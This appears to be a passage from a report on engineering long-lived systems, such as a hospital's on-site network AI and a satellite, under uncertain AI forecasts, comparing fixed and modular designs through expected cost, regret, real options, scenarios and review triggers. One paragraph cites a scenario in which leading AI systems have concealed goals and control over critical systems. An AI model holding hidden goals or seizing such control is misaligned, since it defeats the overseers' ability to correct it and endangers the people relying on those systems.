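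The same reasoning gives the 400 gigabytes a second in the satellite's SV-9 extract. Suppose forecasters expect that, by 2036, an AI model that takes up 40 gigabytes will be able to plan a week of observations, and that it will generate 30,000 word fragments to do so. A simple language model reads all its parameters from memory for each fragment, so a plan requires reading

40 × 30,000 = 1,200,000 gigabytes.

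If the plan has to be ready within 50 minutes, the processor must read 400 gigabytes a second. At 48 gigabytes a second, the figure Sina Auto gives for HW3, the satellite would take almost seven hours. The forecast of the model's size is uncertain, so the bandwidth target is too. If the model could be anywhere from 20 to 80 gigabytes, the processor would need to read 200 to 800 gigabytes a second.

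De Weck and colleagues surveyed 200 firms and found that 62 per cent used roadmaps for strategic investment decisions, but only 11 per cent planned technologies ten years out. De Weck finds this concerning because he thinks technology moves more slowly than many people believe. That is a good reason for an aircraft maker to start early. In AI software, where recent forecasts have mostly predicted advances later than they happened, the stronger reason to plan early is that the hardware around the software will last so long.

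### Choosing a technique and scoring a technology

Designers can choose from many techniques to forecast these targets. Smith, Collins and Mavris (2017) identified 60 in *Survey of Technology Forecasting Techniques for Complex Systems*, using earlier surveys and text mining. They grouped the techniques into families, rated them on 12 criteria, and classified each as quantitative or qualitative. They also separated explorative techniques, which project forwards from the present, from normative ones, which work back from a goal to what it requires.

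Their classification is meant to help designers choose a forecasting technique by the purpose of the forecast, the kind of technology and the effort they can spare. The satellite's designers have data on past models and chips for forecasting memory bandwidth, so a quantitative, explorative technique such as trend extrapolation would suit. For re-certification, the hospital has little data but a clear goal, so it could start from an approved product in 2036 and work back to the trials and rules that approval would require. Choosing by purpose is sensible because past accuracy gives limited guidance. Mullins found no significant difference in accuracy between numerical trends and models.

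How a supplier organises its work can also affect how soon a technology is ready. Pessoa and colleagues simulated a research project with 15 tasks, a team of five and a deadline of 156 weeks. Finished work goes through an internal check and a client's review, and some of it has to be redone. The chance of rework falls from as much as 50 per cent for early tasks, such as feasibility studies, to as little as 10 per cent for the last ones.

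When the team could work on tasks in parallel, the technology had a 90 per cent chance of being mature by about week 70. Doing the tasks one after another delayed that point by about two and a half years, to after week 200, although it cut the time spent on rework by 88 per cent. The technology was the same in both cases, so a satellite team should ask how a supplier plans its work before accepting a delivery date.

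The simulation is a proof of concept with made-up parameters. The paper's text and results table give different project lengths: 72 or 88 weeks for parallel work, and 171 or 208 for sequential work. The simulation treats maturity as the share of tasks completed, and although tasks may need rework, none can turn out to be impossible. It is therefore better suited to modelling the adaptation of an existing AI model to a satellite than to predicting whether a new kind of AI will work.

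Fazzini and Herber's method helps designers compare technologies when a customer has a mission in mind but no written requirements. Experts first estimate L, how much a technology would add to the usefulness of the mission. With the weights from the paper's example, its complexity score is

L × [0.25M + 0.20(1 − C) + 0.20(1 − E) + 0.35I].

M measures immaturity, from 0 at TRL 9 to 1 at TRL 1. C is the experts' confidence in the benefit, E the quality of the evidence and I the difficulty of integration, all between 0 and 1. The example uses invented numbers for a mission to support ground troops from the air. Of four candidate technologies, software that automatically keeps aircraft and weapons out of each other's way has the largest benefit, 0.11. It is at TRL 4 and hard to integrate, with an I of 0.8. The bracket comes to 0.67 and the complexity score to 0.073, the highest of the four.

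Forecasts enter through M, because the method assumes that a technology must reach TRL 6 by the end of the preliminary design review. If designers expect the software to reach TRL 6 by then, the bracketed term falls only from 0.67 to 0.60. Halving the difficulty of integration lowers it to 0.53. With these weights, a good interface improves the score more than a gain of two maturity levels, and designers control the interface.

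In the last step of their method, Fazzini and Herber recommend the architecture with the lowest overall complexity that can still complete the mission. Their formula divides total complexity by total benefit, so a design does not score better for achieving more. The example scores 62 with all four technologies and would score 30 with none, and a lower score is better. Unless designers first decide how much benefit the mission requires, the design without AI will always score better.

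### Milestones set by intuition

In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) objected that roadmaps rarely explain their methods. The roadmaps' milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead often seemed to rest on intuition, and most were not quantified. Brundage also knew of no detailed roadmap for AI.

Several AI roadmaps now exist, but the objection still applies to many of them. The US Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* sets research priorities for two decades, based on three workshops. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL AI Technology Roadmap* describes four lines of research, each leading to an aspirational goal. *The Updated SERC AI and Autonomy Roadmap* (McDermott, 2024) arranges topics such as cognitive assistants and automated model building in stages. These roadmaps are mainly for directing research, so their lack of probabilities is no great fault, but a designer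 would be wrong to treat their goals as forecasts.

IBM's roadmap gives years for its predictions. For 2028, it predicts that "AI will write more software", including code to run itself. This is too vague to test meaningfully, because any increase would count as success.

Roadmaps in other fields have similar weaknesses. Schimpf, Phaal and colleagues (2023), in *Roadmapping Field Study Update 2023*, found wide variation in their quality and scope. Reddy and Sinha (2026), in *A Model-Based Systems Engineering Framework for Technology Roadmaps (MBSE-TRM)*, describe current practice as largely qualitative, led by workshops and reliant on experts. They propose building roadmaps as linked computer models, so that engineers can trace a change in one technology to the products that depend on it. That would make errors easier to find, but the dates entered into the models could still be based on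 intuition.

De Weck's approach is a partial answer, because it requires a figure of merit and a trend for each target. MIT publishes student roadmaps that follow this structure, including some for AI software agents, adaptive cockpits and autonomous ground transport.

The chip industry made numerical forecasts about 15 years ahead. The National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps* reproduces a table from the 1990s that projects chip technologies up to 2007. Later editions covered transistor density, the number of processor cores and power (ITRS, 2015), and the steady shrinking of components drove most of these measures. Like Moore's law, the roadmap was partly self-fulfilling. AI has no single physical quantity that drives its abilities, and an engineer at a hospital or a satellite company has little influence on how fast AI progresses.

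Such an engineer can still replace an intuitive milestone with one that others can check, such as the hospital's target of a week's worth of network changes by the end of 2036. The roadmap could list the target's probability, the panel or model that estimated it, the result that would change it, and the date of the next review. The review should come before the deadline for the part of the design that depends on the forecast.

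## Which architecture should be chosen when the forecasts disagree?

Suppose the hospital group must choose between two designs for the on-site computers that will run its network AI until 2040. In the fixed design, one supplier builds the AI computers, their cooling and their network connections as a single unit. In the modular design, the AI computers connect through a standard interface, with spare power and cooling, so engineers can replace them without rebuilding the rest. The costs and probabilities in this example are invented.

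| Design | Cost to build | Extra cost of a mid-life replacement | Total with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Modular | 112 | 15 | 127 |

If p is the probability that the hospital will have to replace the AI component in mid-life, the expected costs are

fixed: 100 + 60p

modular: 112 + 15p.

Modularity costs 12 more at the start and saves 45 if the replacement happens. The modular design is therefore cheaper on average when p is more than 12/45, or about 27 per cent. Suppose an expert panel's forecast implies a p of 25 per cent and a feedback model's implies 70 per cent:

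| Design | Panel (25%) | Feedback model (70%) | Equal weights (47.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 115 | 142 | 128.5 |
| Modular | 115.75 | 122.5 | 119.1 |

The fixed design is slightly cheaper under the panel's forecast and much more expensive under the model's. The disagreement matters here only because the threshold lies between the two forecasts. If the panel had implied 30 per cent and the model 90, the hospital would choose the modular design whichever forecast it trusted. Even a planner who trusts the panel much more should lean towards modularity, because giving the model a weight of only 4 per cent lifts p above the threshold.

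The same arithmetic gives the maximum value of a better forecast. With equal weights, the hospital would choose the modular design. There is a 52.5 per cent chance that perfect foresight would reveal that no replacement was coming, in which case the hospital would switch designs and save 12. Perfect foresight is therefore worth 6.3 on average, and the hospital should not spend more than that on research or delay.

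### From a capability forecast to p

Panels and feedback models forecast AI capability, which is not the same as p. A better AI might run on the existing computers, or regulators might not approve it. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that much better network AI will exist by 2033, a 60 per cent chance that the installed computers could not run it, and a 50 per cent chance that the hospital could get it approved in time to be useful. If each figure assumes that the previous conditions hold, then

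p = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27 per cent,

which is almost exactly at the threshold. A planner can be nearly certain of fast progress and still have no clear reason to pay for modularity. In this case, a talk with the regulator might help more than another forecast of AGI.

The threshold also depends on when the replacement happens. At 4 per cent annual interest, a saving of 45 in seven years is worth about 34 today, which raises the threshold from 27 to 35 per cent.

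### Choosing by regret

Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost, given what happened. If the hospital has to replace the AI component, the fixed design costs 160 and the modular one 127, so the regret of choosing the fixed design is 33. If no replacement is necessary, the regret of choosing the modular design is 12. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will choose the modular design, without having to estimate the probability of replacement.

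That is useful when forecasters cannot agree on p, but the rule gives the same answer even when everyone agrees that p is 1 per cent, in which case the fixed design would be about 11.6 cheaper on average. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the argument that governments should prepare for early AGI because being unprepared would cost more than preparing needlessly. Taken to extremes, that argument can justify almost any precaution. The hospital should use regret only for possibilities that at least one credible forecaster takes seriously.

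### Flexibility as an option

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, with no obligation to do so. A real option is a similar right over a physical system. By choosing the modular design, the hospital pays 12 for the right to replace its AI component for 15 instead of 60. That right is worth 45p on average, which is 11.25 under the panel's forecast and 31.5 under the model's.

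Richard de Neufville and Stefan Scholtes set out this approach for engineers in *Flexibility in Engineering Design* (2011). Their best-known example, published with Tao Wang in *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (2006), is a multi-storey car park with uncertain future demand. With a single demand forecast, the best design had six levels. When they simulated many demand scenarios, the best fixed design had five levels and an expected net value of about $3.5 million. A four-level car park with columns strong enough to support more levels cost less to build and had an expected net value of about $10.5 million. The owner would lose less if demand was low and could add levels if it was high.

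Designing for the average forecast misses this value because gains and losses are not symmetrical. A five-level car park cannot earn more than five levels' worth of fees, however high demand is.

Owners sometimes use such options decades later. The road bridge over the Tagus in Lisbon opened in 1966 with provision for a railway, and trains began to cross it in 1999. Engineers first had to strengthen it with extra cables, so the early provision reduced the later cost but did not eliminate it.

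A financial analyst can estimate an option's value from the market price of the underlying share. No such market exists for the hospital's AI component, so the value of its option depends on the same disputed p.

### Testing a design against many futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study. Analysts run the plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, search for the conditions that make it fail, revise it and test it again. They choose a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures over one that does best in the most likely future.

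RAND's *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire* (2008) applied the method to the water supply of a fast-growing part of southern California. It tested the local agency's existing plan in 200 futures and found that the plan cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of them. The plan did worst when a drier climate coincided with a large fall in imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. Versions that let the agency monitor conditions and add measures when necessary failed in far fewer futures.

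For the hospital, analysts could vary the extra cost of modularity, the saving on a replacement and p. The modular design is cheaper on average only if p times the saving exceeds its extra cost. If the extra cost is 12 and the saving 15, for example, p must exceed 80 per cent. The planners may then find that their disagreement about AI timelines matters less than how little they know about the interface.

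The number of futures in which a plan fails does not tell us how likely it is to fail. For California, the researchers chose futures that covered a wide range and did not claim that each was equally likely, so the 120 failures do not mean a 60 per cent chance of failure.

### Several changes in one lifetime

By using a single p, we also assume that the hospital will replace its AI at most once. Adam Ross and Donna Rhodes, systems engineers at MIT, developed epoch-era analysis for systems whose conditions change several times during their lives. An epoch is a period in which technology, users' needs and rules stay roughly the same. An era is a sequence of epochs that covers the system's life.

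In one era for the hospital, today's kind of AI might remain adequate until 2040. In another, a new kind of model might require different computers in 2032. In a third, the hospital might replace the computers in 2030 to run cheaper models and again in 2035 to meet new security rules. If each replacement costs the same, the totals are:

| Replacements by 2040 | Fixed | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 112 |
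| One | 160 | 127 |
| Two | 220 | 142 |

The possibility of a second replacement makes the case for modularity much stronger, but a panel that forecasts only the first arrival of a capability gives no information about how likely that replacement is.

Ross, Rhodes and colleagues applied the method to a proposed US system of radar satellites. Their epochs differed in radar technology, budgets and the relative importance of different missions. They looked for designs that offered good value for money in many epochs, including designs that were not the best in any single epoch. An analysis based on a single set of requirements could not have identified these designs. But the method can only account for changes that someone thinks to include in the epochs.

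### Scenarios without probabilities

Planners can use published scenarios instead of writing their own. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, built from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, effects on jobs and global cooperation. AI progress slows in two of the scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one. The office deliberately gives no likelihoods and intends the scenarios for testing policies.

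The scenarios show that slow progress need not mean a low p. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028, and public opposition deters some uses in healthcare. The fixed design could still be risky in that future, because a market correction in 2028 causes many start-ups to collapse. If the hospital's supplier is one of them, the hospital may have to replace its AI even though nothing much better exists. In the notes on how the scenario might develop towards 2040, developers could also find a new model architecture after the slowdown and catch institutions by surprise.

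In "Take-Off", leading AI systems have concealed goals and considerable control over critical systems. The hospital might then want to disconnect its AI quickly without replacing it. A modular design could make that easier, but the cost calculation doesn't include this benefit.

Modularity could win in four of the five scenarios without having an 80 per cent chance of paying off. For the original 2023 set, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties to get 32 possible futures, discarded the implausible ones and had experts vote for the most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. Diversity is a good criterion for a stress test, but it has nothing to do with likelihood. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

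The scenarios have other limits for a decision that runs to 2040. Their main narratives stop in 2030, and the office describes outcomes beyond that as significantly more uncertain. They assume no intervention by the UK government, so a British hospital cannot use them to estimate when a regulator will approve a product. They also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, which may not hold in a heavily regulated field.

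The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used nine yes-or-no questions to build its scenarios, including whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because such futures are unlikely. One of these futures could be the most relevant to a hospital that might run an open-weight model on its own computers. Planners who borrow scenarios should therefore check which futures the scenarios leave out, and why.

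Sarma and colleagues suggest separating investments that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that are worthwhile only on some. For the hospital, recording network faults and keeping a way to run the network by hand probably belong in the first group. Spare cooling for a much larger AI computer belongs in the second, so the planners should write down the forecast that justifies it.

### When to reopen the decision

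The hospital can change its mind cheaply until it signs the construction contract, and it can decide in advance which events should make it reconsider. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed two such triggers for plans that assume slow AI progress: AI that can independently complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

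They also warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance once they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances. For example, AI systems passed professional examinations without any dramatic change in policy. A trigger is more useful if it requires a named person to review the decision by a certain date and leaves the outcome open.

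AI has not clearly reached the threshold of multiweek projects. Faisal reports one-week tasks, and if their length keeps doubling at the latest rate, AI will reach two-week tasks in about March 2027. But the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are measured. For September 2026, Naam infers an 80 per cent METR time horizon of 26.7 hours from general capability scores, but only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own research work. A two-week project, at 40 hours a week, is three times as long as the first figure and 400 times as long as the second. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models did real tasks from Epoch AI's work to the standard it expects of its employees.

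The evidence on automated AI research conflicts. The 46 per cent success rate of OpenAI's agents, also reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is a share of the tasks that researchers hand over, not of all research, so it may be further from the threshold than it looks. If researchers handed over half their work in such tasks, the agents would complete 23 per cent of all the work. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers delegated.

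AI may already have passed the threshold at Anthropic. Cotra estimates a tenfold speed-up, which would put AI's share of the work above half under the Full Takeoff Model's formula. But her estimate rests on METR's study, and METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Small differences in definition can decide whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI makes overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. CFG's threshold is a threefold speed-up of the whole research process. METR's central estimate would fall short of that, but the top of the range Mowshowitz gives would reach it.

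Since a review costs little, the hospital should hold one now instead of waiting for agreement about either trigger. It also needs triggers closer to its own decision, based on facts it can check:

- New network AI products no longer run on the kind of computer it plans to install, which raises p.
- A second supplier adopts the standard interface, which makes the saving on a replacement more certain.
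- The regulator publishes a short procedure for approving new models, which makes a replacement more likely to be worthwhile.

Each trigger also needs a deadline. If the hospital will sign the contract in June 2028 and a redesign takes nine months, news that arrives after September 2027 comes too late to change the design before signing. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if AI changes quickly, so a quarterly check would be sensible.

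### The costs of modularity

The hospital's planners may have understated the drawbacks of modularity. A standard interface can slow the AI down, because engineers cannot tune the connection to one model and one processor. The connectors, spare cooling and empty space cost money even if nobody uses them. An interface that lets several suppliers connect also gives attackers another way in. And if the hospital wants to be able to combine any of five AI models with any of four versions of its network software, somebody has to test 20 combinations.

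The interface may also be out of date by the time the hospital needs it, just as the internet made ISDN equipment obsolete. An interface designed in 2026 could have too little bandwidth or be built for a kind of AI that nobody sells in 2033.

These costs can reverse the decision:

| Assumption | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| Original example | 12 / 45 = 27% |
| 40% chance that the interface is obsolete and saves nothing | 12 / 27 = 44% |
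| Security and certification cost 1 a year for 14 years | 26 / 45 = 58% |
| Both | 26 / 27 = 96% |

With both changes, the fixed design is cheaper even at the feedback model's forecast of 70 per cent. An error in the cost estimates can therefore matter as much as the disagreement between the panel and the model.

The US Navy designed its littoral combat ship so that crews could swap equipment for hunting mines, submarines or small boats. In 2016, after years of delays with that equipment, the Navy decided to give each ship a single mission instead. The modular structure still allowed it to develop the hull and the equipment separately, but crews did not swap equipment frequently, which had been a large part of the justification for the design. Before paying for an interface, the hospital should check that it will have the staff, budget and suppliers to use it.

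The hospital could instead build the fixed design with larger cable ducts and a stronger power supply, which may be better than either original design. This would cost 104 to build and 40 more for a replacement, so the expected cost is 104 + 40p. On the panel's forecast that is 114, compared with 115 for the fixed design and 115.75 for the modular design. The adapted design is the cheapest of the three for any p between 20 and 32 per cent. On the model's forecast its expected cost is 132, and the modular design is still cheaper. Its maximum regret is 17, about half that of the fixed design.

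### What can wait, and what cannot

A team that writes software around an AI model can often redesign that software every year, so it has little need for a forecast of 2040. At the latest doubling time, the METR time horizon grows tenfold in a year. Code that works around a model's present weaknesses, for example by splitting a long task into short steps, may soon be unnecessary. A flexible framework for such code can also be wasted effort, because the team does not yet know which parts will change. It may do better to build something simple, replace it when a better model appears, and add an interface once it has seen which parts change.

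Software is harder to change once the hospital has ten years of fault records in one format or a regulator has certified a particular program. A redesign can then be nearly as slow and expensive as installing new hardware. The planners should treat such software like the building's power supply and decide early how flexible it needs to be.

The satellite's designers have fewer choices. They can reserve power, let the satellite receive new software by radio, and choose a processor that runs many kinds of model instead of one built for today's models. If the operator plans several satellites, it can also launch them in batches and give the later ones newer processors. With a single satellite, the designers can act on a better hardware forecast only until they choose the processor in 2028, twelve years before the satellite retires.
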